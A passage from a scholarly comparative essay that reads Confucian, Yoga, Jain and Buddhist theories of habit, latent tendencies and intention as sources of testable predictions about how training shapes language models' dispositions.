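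Mencius and Xunzi still disagree about where guidance comes from. Mencius tells the learner to look inward for a response that is already there, while Xunzi tells him to look to teachers and rituals. How they treat craft metaphors shows the difference. In *Mencius* 6A1, the philosopher Gaozi says that making people righteous is like carving cups from willow wood, and Mencius objects that a carver has to injure the tree. Xunzi did not share this worry, and in a passage that the Warring States Project sets beside this one, he compares the sage's relation to ritual with a potter's relation to clay.

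The child at the well is a good argument that people have some benevolent impulses, but it doesn't settle whether human nature is good. Hunger and greed are just as spontaneous, so Mencius has to explain why only the benevolent impulses count as human nature. Eno notes that he eventually restricts the term "human nature" to these impulses. Ox Mountain raises a different difficulty. If Mencius always explains bad conduct by saying that something has cut the sprouts back, never that they are missing, no amount of bad conduct can count against him. His claim becomes testable when he says that the shoots should come up again, without anyone planting them, once the cutting and grazing stop.

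### Copying the sages

All the early Confucians put great trust in example. Confucius told a nobleman who proposed to execute wrongdoers that a good ruler is like wind and the common people are like grass, which bends when the wind blows (12.19). Han Feizi (d. 233 BCE), a critic of the Confucians, thought copying exemplars was dangerous. He told of a ruler, Zikuai, who heard that ancient sages had handed their states to worthy ministers, and so handed his own to his minister. The minister governed badly, a neighbouring state conquered the country, and Zikuai died.

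Lewis draws on the philosopher Eric Hutton, who noticed that Bernard Williams had raised a similar objection to modern virtue ethics. An act that is right for someone who has a virtue can be wrong for someone still trying to acquire it. Suppose a glutton who wants to become temperate goes to a party with a buffet. A temperate guest can stand beside the food and chat, but if the glutton copies her, he will overeat, so he should stay away from the table.

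Hutton suggests in reply that beginners should have their own model, made up of modest actions that are safe for them, while the sages remain the distant goal. A similar idea appears in the *Analects* (19.12). The disciple Ziyou mocks the students of another disciple, Zixia, for being good at sweeping floors, answering questions and leaving a room politely but knowing nothing fundamental. Zixia replies that what students learn first matters, and that only a sage masters the Way from beginning to end.

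Lewis argues that Xunzi's ritual is a training of this kind. It gives beginners simple things to do. Unlike copying, it also trains the feelings that belong to an act, the control of desire, and an understanding of the act's purpose. That understanding should help in a new situation. During a pandemic, for example, a firm handshake is no longer courteous, but someone who knows it was meant to show respect can find another way to show it.

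Lewis recognizes that a beginner who can tell a good adaptation from a bad one has little left to learn, and that if he relies on a teacher, the result depends on the teacher's judgment and on his own ability to choose a good teacher. Lewis's main answer is that every kind of education carries such risks. That is fair, but it shows only that ritual is no worse than other methods. Ritual works well for the glutton because it starts him on something he can manage. Zikuai's case is harder, since he could have practiced the forms of handing over power endlessly without learning whether this minister deserved it.

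### The village worthy

Confucius particularly disliked the type of person translators call the village worthy or, in Eno's version, the village charmer. In *Analects* 17.13 he calls such people thieves of virtue. In *Mencius* 7B37, a student asks why, given that the whole village calls the man good. Mencius answers that nobody can find fault with his conduct, and he seems loyal at home and incorruptible in public. But he goes along with whatever the age approves of, everyone likes him, and he is sure he is always right, so he can never start on the Way. Confucius hated him as he hated weeds that look like young grain.

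Confucius preferred even the reckless and the timid, whose faults are visible, to the village worthy. The reckless do not live up to their great ambitions. The timid at least have things they refuse to do. The village worthy has no such limit, because his standard is whatever pleases the people around him.

He resembles the styrofoam dish that breaks like a fragile one. His behaviour matches the virtuous person's as long as his neighbours happen to approve of virtue, so watching him longer in the same village will not expose him, though watching him in a different village might. *Analects* 13.24 gives another check. When a disciple asks about a man whom everyone in the village loves, Confucius says that is not good enough, and that it would be better if the good people loved him and the bad people hated him.

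A Confucian would expect reinforcement learning from human preferences to produce village worthies unless the people whose preferences are used are good judges.

### Support from outside

Lewis names Deborah Mower, Hagop Sarkissian and Edward Slingerland among the philosophers who have used Confucian ritual to answer the situationist objection. They accept much of the evidence that surroundings strongly affect how people act, and argue that a community should therefore arrange those surroundings well. Ritual does this by showing people what kind of occasion they are at and which response suits it. At a funeral, where strong emotions could lead people to act in many different ways, the rites direct their attention and give them something fitting to do.

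The early texts support this reading. Mencius observes that most young men behave well after good harvests and viciously after bad ones, and denies that they were born different (6A7). He tells King Xuan that only a gentleman can keep a constant heart without a secure living (1A7). He also advises people to choose their trade carefully, because an arrow maker worries that his arrows won't wound people and a shield maker worries that his shields won't protect them (2A7).

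However, if good conduct depends on ritual surroundings, it may end when they do, and then Doris is right that most people have only local traits. Xunzi's image of bent wood suggests the stronger claim that after years of ritual a person no longer needs its support. Both claims can be true if ritual changes a few people in this way while most continue to depend on it.

The evidence from schools is thin. Lewis reports that a 2010 evaluation of seven American character-education programmes found no improvement over three years in the children who took part, compared with those who did not. But a programme in twenty primary schools in Hawaii cut suspensions by 70%. Neither result concerns ritual in particular, and Lewis acknowledges that few researchers have studied classroom rituals directly.

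### What Mencius and Xunzi lead one to expect

On Xunzi's account, as on Aristotle's, pretraining is upbringing, because a model that has read a vast body of human writing has already accumulated much custom, good and bad. On Mencius's account, the sprouts would be whatever decent responses a model gives before its developers train it to behave well. Researchers can look for these responses before that training, so Mencius's defenders need not guess afterwards what they were.

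*Does a narrow practice spread?* Mencius should expect good conduct in one area to stay there, as the king's pity for the ox did, unless the training also connects it with other cases. It could then spread a long way, even to cases with little surface resemblance. A similarity baseline would not predict that a few linking examples make so much difference. Xunzi should expect broad good conduct only from broad and consistent training. He departs from the baseline in thinking that small courtesies build a general attitude of respect, which should then show in more serious matters. On bad practice, Mencius's example of the arrow maker gives some reason to expect that work aimed at harm will affect how people behave outside it, but the reason is weak because he never says that arrow makers are cruel at home.

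*Does the act count, or its purpose?* Purpose matters a great deal to Mencius. He thinks right acts that leave the heart dissatisfied do not build character, and the village worthy performs right acts all his life without becoming good. If so, training a model on identical outputs with different purposes should leave it with different dispositions. On Xunzi's view, the difference should be smaller, at least early on, because beginners perform rituals before they see the point of them. But Xunzi still cares about motive, and Stalnaker notes in *Xunzi on Self-Cultivation* that he scorns students who use their learning to win favour.

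*Are reasons needed?* Mencius rejects Gaozi's rule that someone who cannot find support for an action in the teachings should not look for it in the heart. If he is right, explanations should help when they start from a response the learner already has, and doctrine that doesn't should have little effect. Xunzi wants reflection alongside practice, and his curriculum puts texts before ritual. Lee develops this part of Xunzi in *Virtue and Virtuosity*. According to Lewis's summary, Lee holds that the classics train students to think and feel in ways that make them more receptive to ritual. On this reading, Xunzi would expect exemplary texts to make later practice more effective, whereas Aristotle would have practice come first. Experiments with stories can test Xunzi's prediction.

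Mencius and Xunzi disagree about what must be present before practice begins. For Mencius, the learner must already show the right response somewhere, however weakly, so training should work quickly where that response exists and badly where it doesn't. Xunzi requires only the capacity to learn, so the amount and consistency of the training should matter more than the starting point.

*How durable is the result?* Mencius should expect training that forces a model far from its existing tendencies to give a brittle result, like the plants in Song. If harmful training has weakened a good tendency, he should expect the tendency to partly recover when that training stops, without new lessons in goodness, unless the damage went on for very long. Xunzi thinks forcing is how character gets its shape, so he should expect the effects of training, good or bad, to last until the model is retrained, as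 bent wood keeps its curve until someone steams it again.

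## Yoga, Nyāya and Jain accounts of the traces action leaves

Indian philosophers thought that most of what past actions leave in a person stays hidden until the right occasion comes. Their word for the trace that an experience or action leaves is *saṃskāra*. A *vāsanā* is a lingering tendency that builds up from such traces. The word literally means "perfuming", like the scent that stays in a cloth.

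Vyāsa, the earliest commentator on the *Yoga Sūtra*, writes that every mental activity leaves traces of its own kind, which produce more activity of that kind. This cycle continues until deep concentration stops it. The *Yoga Sūtra*, the founding text of the Yoga school, is a set of 196 aphorisms that Patañjali compiled around 400 CE. Many are too short to understand without Vyāsa's commentary.

### What makes a trace strong

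The most exact account of how traces form comes from Vaiśeṣika, a school of natural philosophy closely allied with the Nyāya school of logic. Praśastapāda, who wrote Vaiśeṣika's standard handbook in about the sixth century, says that a strong trace comes from vividness, repetition or attentive interest. Jha (1915) translates the handbook and Śrīdhara's tenth-century commentary on it in *Padarthadharmasamgraha and Nyayakandali*.

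Praśastapāda's example of vividness is a man from the south who sees a camel for the first time and remembers it for the rest of his life. Repetition strengthens the traces of study, the arts and physical exercise. His example of attentive interest is a lake where, people say, silver and golden lotuses appear at midnight on one night of the year. The crowd on the bank watches the water intently, sees the lotuses only for a moment and never forgets them.

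Śrīdhara asks which repetition produces a lasting memory. He rules out the first, because a single ordinary experience leaves no lasting memory, and the last on its own, because all the earlier practice would then be pointless. He concludes that each repetition works together with the trace left by the previous one, all the way back to the first. The toy model described earlier learns in much the same way, since each step starts from the scores that the previous step produced. The model also fits the camel example, because a surprising example leaves a large gap between prediction and target and so causes a large change, but its arithmetic has no term for the learner's own interest.

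Śrīdhara also rejected Maṇḍana Miśra's view that a trace can revive only the thing that produced it. He argued that a listener hears the sounds of a word one at a time, and none of them means anything alone, but their traces together produce an understanding of the word. Maṇḍana explained this by a separate unit of meaning that the sounds reveal, which Śrīdhara thought unnecessary. If Śrīdhara is right, many small traces can together produce an ability that none of them contained.

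A stored trace has no effect until something triggers it. Another passage of the *Padarthadharmasamgraha and Nyayakandali* describes how a cue and a trace together produce a memory, which leads to desire or aversion. For example, a man who once won at dice hears dice rattling, remembers winning, wants to play and joins the game, and his playing leaves another trace.

### Practice against old traces

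Patañjali defines practice as the effort to keep the mind steady (1.13). Practice becomes firm when a person keeps it up for a long time, without a break and with care (1.14). In his commentary, in the Sanskrit *Yoga-sutra with Bhasya*, Vyāsa explains that careful practice goes with austerity, continence, knowledge and faith, so, like Praśastapāda, he does not treat repetition alone as enough.

Practice can also work against existing traces. A yogi who has given up violence, lying and theft may still catch himself thinking that he will kill someone who has done wrong, or take another man's money. Patañjali tells him to cultivate the opposite (2.33), and Vyāsa supplies the thoughts to use, translated by Prasada (1924) in *Yoga-sutras (with Vyasa and Vachaspati Mishra)*. The yogi should remind himself that he took refuge in yoga because the world was burning him, that yoga protects all living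 beings, and that if he went back to what he has given up, he would be like a dog that licks up its own vomit. He therefore repeats a reason for not going back, as well as replacing a cruel feeling with a kind one.

A commentary on aphorism 3.9, in *Yoga Sutra 3.09 extravertive saṃskara is overcome*, explains that stopping a bad thought does not remove its trace, because a trace is not itself a thought. But stopping thoughts leaves its own trace, which can come to dominate the old one. The traces of meditative insight also block others (1.50). In the end the yogi must quiet even these (1.51), a step that *Yoga Sutra 1.51 the samskara of inhibition suppresses the samskaras* describes as concentration "without seed". Aristotle and Xunzi wanted a well-formed character, which for Patañjali is a stage on the way to a mind in which no traces are at work.

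### Present but not showing

Patañjali lists five afflictions: ignorance, the sense of "I", desire, aversion and clinging to life. Ignorance means taking what is impermanent, impure and painful for its opposite, and seeing a self where there is none. It is the field in which the other four grow, and each of those four can be in any of four states (2.4). Vyāsa adds a fifth state that only accomplished yogis reach. His commentary and a sub-commentary traditionally attributed to the philosopher Śaṅkara both give examples, which appear in *Yoga Sutra 2.04 ignorance is the place of germination of I-am-ness*.

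| State | Condition of the affliction | Example or image |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Only a potential, which awakens when the person meets its object | A seed in the ground |
| Weakened | Feeble, because the person has cultivated its opposite | Lust, after reflection on the worthlessness of the body |
| Interrupted | Out of sight while another affliction takes its turn, then back in its old form | Anger during a moment of desire |
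| Active | In possession of the mind | Caitra's love for a particular woman |
| Burnt | Unable to arise even when the person meets its object | Barley that an oven has scorched |

Vyāsa points out that Caitra (the commentators' stock name for an ordinary man) can love one woman without being indifferent to others. His desire for them is temporarily dormant or weakened, so it would be a mistake to judge him by his present conduct.

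The boundary between dormant and weakened afflictions is not always clear. Vyāsa says that a dormant affliction awakens when it meets its object, but the sub-commentary also counts an affliction as dormant when its causes are present and an opposing force is holding it down.

An opponent in the sub-commentary suggests that unseen anger doesn't exist. The reply is that an eye looking at a jar doesn't cease to exist because it isn't looking at an elephant. This comparison is weak, because we have separate evidence that the eye exists. The anger's return is better evidence. If it comes back in its old form as soon as the desire fades, something has probably lasted in between. The opponent later asks why anyone should call something an affliction while it has no effect, since an enemy who hasn't been born can't hurt anybody. The reply is that an affliction keeps its power to do harm even while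 out of sight, so a person should act against it before it appears.

In Book IV, Patañjali applies the same idea to all of a person's tendencies. He writes that only those tendencies appear "for which the conditions are favourable" (4.8, as translated in *Yoga-sutras (Vedanta Commentaries)*).

### The Jains: passion makes karma stick

Jains also thought that actions leave something behind, but they took it to be a fine kind of matter that binds to the soul. Umāsvāti set out the theory in the *Tattvārtha Sūtra* in the fourth or fifth century. Every activity of body, speech or mind lets karmic matter flow into the soul (6.1–2). If the passions of anger, pride, deceit or greed are present, the matter sticks like dust to wet leather; otherwise it touches the soul and drops off at once (6.5).

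Bound karma has a type, a duration, a strength and a quantity, which are traditionally compared to the flavour, keeping time, sweetness and quantity of the milk a cow makes from grass (8.4). Sanghavi and Dixit, in *Tattvartha Sutra*, explain that activity fixes the type and quantity of karma a person takes in, while passion fixes how long it stays and how strongly it acts. Wiley (2011), in *The Significance Of Adhyavasāya In Jain Karma Theory*, cites Nathmal Tatia's point that passions also determine which activities a person undertakes, so the two causes are not fully separate.

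The Jain theory also has a loop, in which karma from earlier actions comes to fruition as passion, and the passion binds new karma. Wiley describes four grades of passion. Jains call the strongest "pursuers from the limitless past". The next grade prevents a person from taking even a layperson's vows, and a weaker one prevents the full vows of a monk or nun. The weakest passions only "smoulder", and make monks and nuns careless. Strong passion makes bad karma more intense and good karma less so. On the path to liberation, suppressing deluding karma frees the soul from it only for a short time, while destroying it frees the soul permanently.

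For the Jains, karma depends on the act as well as the state of mind. A man who knowingly shoots a deer binds more severe karma than one who aims at a lifeless target and hits a deer by mistake, but the second man still binds some (6.7). Buddhists, who identified karma with intention, disputed this. Jains also count 108 states in which a person can act (6.9). He may plan, prepare or carry out an act, with body, speech or mind. He may do it himself, have it done or approve of it, from any of the four passions (3 × 3 × 3 × 4).

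Patañjali gives a similar list for violence (2.34). According to *Yoga Sutra 2.34 meditation on their opposite*, it can come from greed, anger or delusion. Someone who kills because he believes it will earn him merit acts from delusion, and his sincere good purpose does not excuse him.

### What stands without rebirth

All these authors believed in rebirth, and some of their claims depend on it. The "conditions" in aphorism 4.8 are the ripening of past karma, which gives a person a particular kind of life, rather than everyday circumstances. Mitra's translation in *Yoga-sutras (with Bhoja's Rajamartanda)* is closer to the Sanskrit, and says that the tendencies that appear are those "suitable to its fruition". Nobody who rejects rebirth can accept this claim as it stands. But the idea that a tendency stays dormant until the right occasion doesn't depend on rebirth, since Vyāsa says the same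 of a dormant affliction, and everything in Caitra's story happens in one lifetime.

The three sources of a strong trace, the effect of cultivating the opposite, and the difference between suppressing a tendency and removing it also make sense without the metaphysics, because in each case someone could observe both cause and effect within one life. The same is true of the Jain claim that an act done in passion leaves a stronger and more lasting mark. Karmic matter and the types of karma that fix a person's lifespan and next body do depend on the metaphysics. The burnt seed is a borderline case. Vyāsa ties it to a yogi's last birth, but the psychological claim that some changes leave a tendency unable to respond to its object at all does not require rebirth.

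Yoga authors hold that traces and ignorance have always existed, like seeds and sprouts, so they have no first action to explain. Śrīdhara says that the pain of being born destroys all memory of past lives. If so, hardly anyone could check whether they had lived before. Without rebirth, a person's first action must come from something other than the traces of earlier actions. Heredity can provide that starting point for human beings, and pretraining can provide it for a language model's later training.

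### Expectations for trained models

These accounts differ most from the others on durability, because they allow a tendency to persist without showing in conduct. If they are right, training that only stops an unwanted output should leave the underlying tendency in place, while training in an opposing response should weaken it. In either case, the tendency may return under the conditions in which it formed. The similarity baseline also predicts this, because the old examples are the most similar ones under those conditions, so a return alone doesn't favour the Yoga account.

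Retraining would be a better test. A dormant tendency should return after far fewer examples than a model that never had it would need. The toy model has no dormant tendency to restore. After four repetitions of the wanted answer, four of the opposite answer return the wanted answer's probability to 26% and the two scores to −0.02 and 1.02, almost exactly where they started. With billions of weights, two versions of a large model could give the same answers on every test but differ in what they would relearn quickly. Experiments have to settle whether they do. As with any claim that a disposition is masked, defenders of the account must also name the cue beforehand.

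On the Yoga account, the effects of a narrow practice should spread to other situations that involve the same motive. Greed practised in one kind of dealing should appear wherever there is something to be greedy for, even on an unfamiliar subject. The account also traces the vices to a common root, ignorance, which Aristotle did not do. But Vyāsa says that ignorance feeds the other afflictions, not that each of them feeds ignorance, so he gives only weak support for expecting one kind of wrongdoing to make a model bad in general.

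The Jain account gives the firmest prediction about purpose. Suppose developers train two models on the same harmful outputs, but only one model's training text gives a malicious motive for them. Both models should acquire some tendency to do harm, but it should be stronger and last longer in the model whose training text included the motive. This prediction treats a motive described in text as a stand-in for passion, which a Jain might not accept.

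Reasons should help most when the learner rehearses them when tempted, as Vyāsa's yogi does, and when they correct a mistaken view instead of condemning a single act. An explanation the learner encounters only once should have little effect. Unlike Aristotle, Vyāsa lets the learner study the reasons before good habits have formed.

In these accounts, no learner starts blank. Pretraining would leave a model with traces of every sort of character people have written about, most of them dormant. A little further training should then bring out a great deal, as long as it suits something already there. If a role can take the place of the "kind of life" in aphorism 4.8, training a model into a role should also bring out the role's other tendencies, including some absent from the training examples. The similarity baseline does not predict this, but the prediction depends on the interpreter's substitution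 of a role for a life, which Patañjali does not make.

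## Buddhist accounts: intention, repetition and seeds

The Buddha, who taught in northern India in the fifth century BCE, defined karma as intention (*cetanā*). "Intention, I tell you, is kamma," he says in *Penetrative*, a discourse that the Theravāda school preserved in Pali (*kamma* is the Pali form of *karma*). A person who intends something acts on it through body, speech or thought.

Cetanā, or intention, is smaller than a plan or an aim in life. Karunanayaka (2026), in *Beyond “Mixed Motives”*, explains that the Abhidhamma, the systematic psychology of the Theravāda school, lists it among seven factors that occur in every conscious moment. People therefore intend something whenever they are conscious, and an intention is good or bad depending on whether greed, hatred or delusion comes with it. According to *Basic Principles*, an unintended act has karmic results only if it comes from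 carelessness about something the person was reasonably responsible for.

### The dispute with the Jains

The Jains put more weight on bodily action. In *The Teaching to Upāli*, a Jain ascetic tells the Buddha that his own teacher recognises three "rods" (body, speech and mind) and thinks the bodily rod does the most to produce bad karma. The Buddha answers that mental action does the most. Upāli, a prominent lay follower of the Jains, sets out to refute him, and the Buddha replies with a series of cases.

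In the first, a sick Jain refuses cold water and dies without it. Upāli says he will be reborn among gods called "Attached-in-Mind", because his mind was still bound when he died. The man's body had kept the rule, so his state of mind must explain the result. In the second, a carefully restrained Jain kills many small creatures as he walks up and down. Upāli says his teacher does not consider this greatly blameworthy unless the man intends it, and admits that intention belongs to the mental rod. The Buddha then asks who could destroy the town of Nālandā in an instant. Upāli says fifty men could not, but a seer with psychic powers could with one act of hatred.

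The second case is the best argument, because it shows that even the Jains let intention affect how bad an act is. But it doesn't show that unintended killing leaves nothing behind, and Umāsvāti, the Jain author discussed earlier, held that it leaves a little. The case of the seer only compares how much damage bodily and mental acts could do, and it depends on psychic powers. A Buddhist commentary, which *Sutta 56* summarises, attributes to the Jains a more extreme view than Umāsvāti's, that bodily and verbal acts create karma without the mind, just as branches sway in the wind.

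The Buddha ranked mental action highest. A note in dhamma.gift's *Majjhima Nikāya* suggests that he did so because there is no karma without intention. The ancient commentary instead holds that by mental action he meant wrong view, which he elsewhere calls the most blameworthy thing. On that reading, a person's general view of the world matters more than what he intends on any one occasion.

Jains and Buddhists also drew different practical conclusions. Jains tried to exhaust their old karma. A note in dhamma.gift's *Aṅguttara Nikāya* explains that the Buddha thought this hopeless because people have been accumulating karma for so long that using it up would take practically forever. He told his followers instead to eliminate the defilements, such as greed and hatred, that allow karma to ripen.

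### Thinking as practice

In *Two Sorts of Thinking*, the Buddha recalls that before his awakening he separated his thoughts of sensuality, ill will and harm from those of renunciation, goodwill and harmlessness. Whatever a monk keeps thinking about, he says, "becomes the inclination of his awareness". On this account, a person could become cruel by brooding, without hurting anyone. Aristotle's examples of practice, by contrast, are nearly all outward acts.

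The Buddha compares managing his thoughts to herding cows. While the crops are ripening, a cowherd has to tap and poke his cows to keep them out of the fields, because he foresees a flogging or a fine if they get in. After the harvest, he can rest under a tree and keep the cows in mind. Bad thoughts need the same active control as cows near ripening crops, but awareness is enough for good thoughts, which still tire the body if they go on too long.

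When the Buddha noticed that a bad thought led to harm for himself or others, the thought subsided. In *The Exhortation to Rāhula at Mango Stone* he teaches a similar test to his son Rāhula, who was seven years old according to the commentary. Rāhula should ask before, during and after every act of body, speech or mind whether it harms himself or anyone else. If he expects harm, he should not act, and if he notices it partway through, he should stop. If he discovers afterwards that a bodily or verbal act did harm, he should confess it to his teacher or an observant companion. If the act was mental, he should feel ashamed of it. In either case, he should hold back in future. If the act did no harm, he should be glad and keep training. Rāhula thus learns the reason for good conduct while he is still learning the conduct, whereas Aristotle wanted good habits to come first.

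The Buddha also warns Rāhula that a person who feels no shame at telling a deliberate lie will do any evil. He compares such a person to a war elephant that fights with its feet, head and tusks but protects its trunk. Once it uses its trunk too, the trainer knows that it has given up its life to the king and will do anything. Using the trunk shows that the elephant has changed but does not cause the change. Shameless lying may likewise reveal a general lack of restraint without causing it. But the Buddha then tells Rāhula not to lie even as a joke, which suggests that he thought the practice mattered too.

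### Latent tendencies and how to uproot them

A monk named Māluṅkyaputta correctly lists five "fetters" that tie people to rebirth, including ill will and belief in a lasting self, but the Buddha still criticises him. According to the commentary that dhamma.gift cites, the monk thought that a fetter binds people only while it is active. The Buddha's counterexample is a baby, who has no notion of "beings" and so cannot feel ill will towards them, but already has a latent tendency (*anusaya*) to ill will.

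A critic could say that the baby has only the capacity to acquire ill will, which is all Xunzi would have required. Both descriptions fit the baby's present behaviour, but a capacity has to be developed by training or experience, while a latent tendency needs only a trigger. Waldron, in *A Buddhist theory of Unconscious Mind (ālaya-vijñāna)*, explains that the trigger is usually a feeling. Pleasure tends to arouse greed, pain aversion, and a neutral feeling ignorance. People then act on the response, and the act strengthens the tendency. Waldron admits that the early texts are somewhat circular here, because they explain a greedy response to pleasure by a tendency to greed.

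Theravāda commentators distinguished three levels of a defilement. Buddhaghosa, the most influential of them, matched each level with a part of Buddhist training in the fifth century CE:

| Level | Ill will at this level | Training that deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Acted out | Harsh words or blows | Moral conduct, which restrains it |
| Risen up | Anger that takes over the mind | Concentration, which suppresses it |
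| Latent | A tendency with no present sign | Insight, which uproots it |

In *The Longer Exhortation to Māluṅkya* the trained disciple abandons ill will "together with its latent tendency". The Buddha says that the disciple cannot skip the earlier stages, just as nobody can reach a tree's heartwood without cutting through the bark and sapwood. The disciple first enters deep concentration. Then he sees that even this peaceful state is impermanent, painful and not a self, and turns his mind away from it. To uproot a tendency, he must therefore see things differently as well as stop doing or feeling something. Even then, a faint sense of "I am" can remain in a disciple who has cut all five fetters.

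### One moment strengthens the next

The Abhidhamma describes the mind as a rapid series of separate moments. A normal response to an object includes seven active moments in a row, in which a person responds well or badly. Under the repetition condition (*āsevana*), each active moment strengthens the next and passes on its moral character. *The Buddhist Philosophy of Relations* (Ledi Sayādaw, 1986) calls this condition "habitual recurrence" and lists it twelfth among twenty-four ways in which one thing can condition another.

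The repetition condition operates within one short run of moments, so it cannot explain a lifelong habit by itself. Karunanayaka therefore adds a second condition, "decisive support", through which a whole run influences later ones. A greedy person finds the first gift difficult, but each gift strengthens non-greed and makes the next easier.

Karunanayaka reads each run as growing stronger until the seventh moment. This doesn't fit well with the traditional ranking, which the article also reports. In that ranking, the first moment has the weakest karmic force, the seventh has the second weakest, and the greatest force is in the middle of the run.

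Repetition can also lead to a different kind of consciousness. Wisdom Library describes a meditator about to enter absorption, a state of deep concentration. Four moments of ordinary wholesome consciousness follow one another, each strengthening the next, and the last strengthens the first moment of absorption.

### What different misdeeds have in common

Greed, hatred and delusion are the three roots of bad conduct. Ledi Sayādaw compares greed to the roots of a tree, which draw up sap and carry it to the crown. If a man is in love with a woman, lust feeds everything he does, says and thinks about her. Once he gives up the lust, that conduct gives way to conduct with a different root. We therefore cannot tell whether two acts have the same root by whether they look alike.

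According to the Abhidhamma, greed and hatred never occur in the same moment, but every bad moment contains delusion, restlessness, shamelessness (a lack of conscience) and recklessness (a lack of concern about doing wrong). A thief and a bully have different motives, but both practise these four. Good moments always contain conscience and concern about doing wrong.

Good and bad factors cannot occur together, so no single moment has mixed motives. Karunanayaka argues that when a man lies to save someone's life, compassion and the intention to deceive alternate very quickly. His compassion is real, but it does not make the moments of deceit good.

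These rules and the repetition condition give a reason to expect one kind of wrongdoing to encourage others. Each theft should strengthen shamelessness as well as greed, and shamelessness makes every other misdeed easier. The warning to Rāhula about lying also supports this expectation. Vyāsa's account of ignorance gave weaker support for it.

### Seeds and the dyed flower

Buddhists divided the mind into moments, which made latent tendencies hard to explain. Suppose a man with a bad temper is giving food to a beggar. If his ill will is active at that moment, the gift cannot be a good act. If it is absent, he is free from ill will until he next gets angry. If it is present but inactive, an analysis that recognises only what affects the present moment seems to have no place for it. Waldron describes how Buddhist schools argued over this problem. The Sarvāstivāda school proposed an additional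 factor, "possession", that links a person to his past karma. Critics thought it had been invented just to solve the problem.

Vasubandhu, a philosopher of the fourth or fifth century, used the image of a seed (*bīja*) in his *Abhidharmakośa* to explain how an intention can have a later result. A seed produces a shoot, which leads to a stem, leaves, a flower and finally fruit. The seed is gone by then, but it started the series that produced the fruit. An intention likewise changes the series of mental states that follows it, until one of those states can produce the result.

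His other example is a citron flower dyed with red lac. The flower withers, and the fruit that grows from it is red inside. The dye reddens the fruit by changing the growing plant, not by putting a small red fruit in the stem. Vasubandhu adds that the red part of the fruit will not produce more red fruit, and he uses this to explain why a result of karma does not automatically produce further results.

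Vasubandhu did not count a seed as a separate real thing, because the term only describes what the series can do. On this view, past acts still affect a person's later choices. Coseru notes in *Karma, Rebirth, and Mental Causation* that Vasubandhu traced the intention behind an act partly to earlier intentions. A language model's weights store its training in a comparable way, usually without a separate copy of any example.

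### The storehouse consciousness

The Yogācāra school, developed mainly by Vasubandhu and his half-brother Asaṅga, held that seeds needed somewhere to persist. Meditators reported a state in which all ordinary mental activity stops, and the school had to explain how it starts again. Its thinkers proposed a storehouse consciousness (*ālaya-vijñāna*), which continues beneath perception and thought and carries the seeds. They compared it to a stream, with seeing, hearing and thinking as its waves.

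The storehouse and conduct affect each other in a loop:

1. A seed in the storehouse produces a perception, thought or act when conditions allow.
2. That activity "perfumes" the storehouse, which means that it plants a new seed or strengthens an old one.
3. The new or stronger seed makes similar activity more likely later.

Reinforcement learning contains a similar loop, since the model trains on its own answers. In the toy model described earlier, if a trainer rewards the wanted answer without showing it to the model, and the model gives that answer with probability $p$, the average gradient for the answer's score is $p(1-p)$. This is about 0.01 when the model gives the answer 1% of the time and 0.25 when it gives it half the time. If the trainer instead supplies the answer for the model to copy, the gradient is $1-p$, or 0.99 and 0.5 in the same two cases. Copying therefore has a much larger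 effect on rare answers. An important difference is that a model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, whereas Yogācāra authors thought that people plant seeds in the storehouse throughout their lives.

Not everything can plant a seed. The Chinese monk Xuanzang set out the conditions in 659 in the *Cheng Weishi Lun*, a treatise based on Indian commentaries on Vasubandhu:

| Applies to | Condition | What it rules out |
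|---|---|---|
| What receives the perfume | It continues without a break | Sight, hearing and other kinds of awareness that stop and start |
| What receives the perfume | It is neither good nor bad | States with a strong moral character of their own |
| What receives the perfume | It is independent and open to change | Factors that depend on another state, and anything unchanging |
| What perfumes | It arises and ceases | Anything unchanging |
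| What perfumes | It is active and strong | Weak states that merely result from past karma |
| What perfumes | It can increase or decrease | A Buddha's virtue, which is already complete |
| Both | They occur together in the same person | Other people's minds, and past or future moments |

Only the storehouse meets all the conditions for receiving perfume. Because it is morally neutral, it can hold the seeds of both generosity and hatred. The bad-tempered man can therefore give food to a beggar without losing his tendency to anger. The condition about strength is similar to Praśastapāda's view that interest and vividness make a trace strong.

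The *Cheng Weishi Lun* also records a dispute about where seeds come from. Some Yogācāra thinkers held that all seeds have always been present and that perfuming only makes them grow, while others held that perfuming creates every seed. The treatise accepts that some seeds have always been present and that perfuming creates others. On this view, practice can strengthen a tendency a person already has or add a new one.

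### Does the storehouse bring back the self?

Buddhists deny that a person has a lasting self, but the storehouse seems to fill much of the role a self would. It lasts throughout a person's life, carries the results of their actions, and passes into the next life. Yogācāra thinkers recognized that it could be mistaken for a self. In one of their scriptures, the *Saṃdhinirmocana Sūtra*, the Buddha says he did not teach the storehouse to the ignorant for that reason.

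Yogācāra authors replied that the storehouse exists only from moment to moment, as a stream does, and that every act changes it. Waldron gives the Buddhist argument that an unchanging self could neither act nor experience the results of action, since both are events in time. Yogācāra authors also explained why the storehouse is mistaken for a self. They described a further mental process that constantly takes the storehouse as its object and thinks "this is I".

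The reply works against an unchanging self, which was the Buddhists' main target. It works less well against someone who uses "self" to mean only whatever connects a person's earlier acts with their later character, since the storehouse does that. Yogācāra authors could accept such a self as a convenient way of speaking, but they would still have to explain why the connection needs a separate consciousness, when Vasubandhu used the dyed flower to explain it without one. Their best answer is the case of a meditator whose ordinary mental activity stops completely. That answer would be much weaker if the living body could restart the mind.

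### What the Buddhist accounts lead one to expect

According to the Abhidhamma, every harmful intention includes shamelessness and delusion, so training a model in one kind of harm should make it more harmful even in unrelated subjects. The similarity baseline does not predict this spread, and Aristotle's view that the vices are separate counts against it. After practising greed, a model should become less concerned about harm in general, but not equally prone to every vice. Practice in one kind of good conduct should also spread, because every good moment of mind includes conscience, whereas Aristotle thought that good conduct spreads only with practical wisdom.

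On the Buddhist account, identical outputs with different intentions should leave different dispositions. An act without harmful intention or carelessness should leave no harmful tendency, though a Jain would still expect a small one. The immediate intention is the one that counts, so practice in deceiving people should leave a tendency to deceive even if the motive is kind. Writing a false sentence for someone who asked for an example of one involves no deceit, though the warning about lying in jest makes this case less certain. An interpreter also has to decide whose intention counts for a model. The most practical choice is the intention that the training text gives to the speaker, because an observer can identify it before the experiment.

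Giving a learner reasons should help from the beginning, especially when the reasons concern who will suffer and the learner applies them to particular acts. Because thinking is a kind of practice, training a model on examples of deliberation should change how it acts, even if the examples never show the final act. Aristotle would expect this training to do little unless the model also practised acting. Asaṅga also held that hearing the Buddha's teaching perfumes the mind, which gives some reason to expect texts about good conduct to prepare a model for later training.

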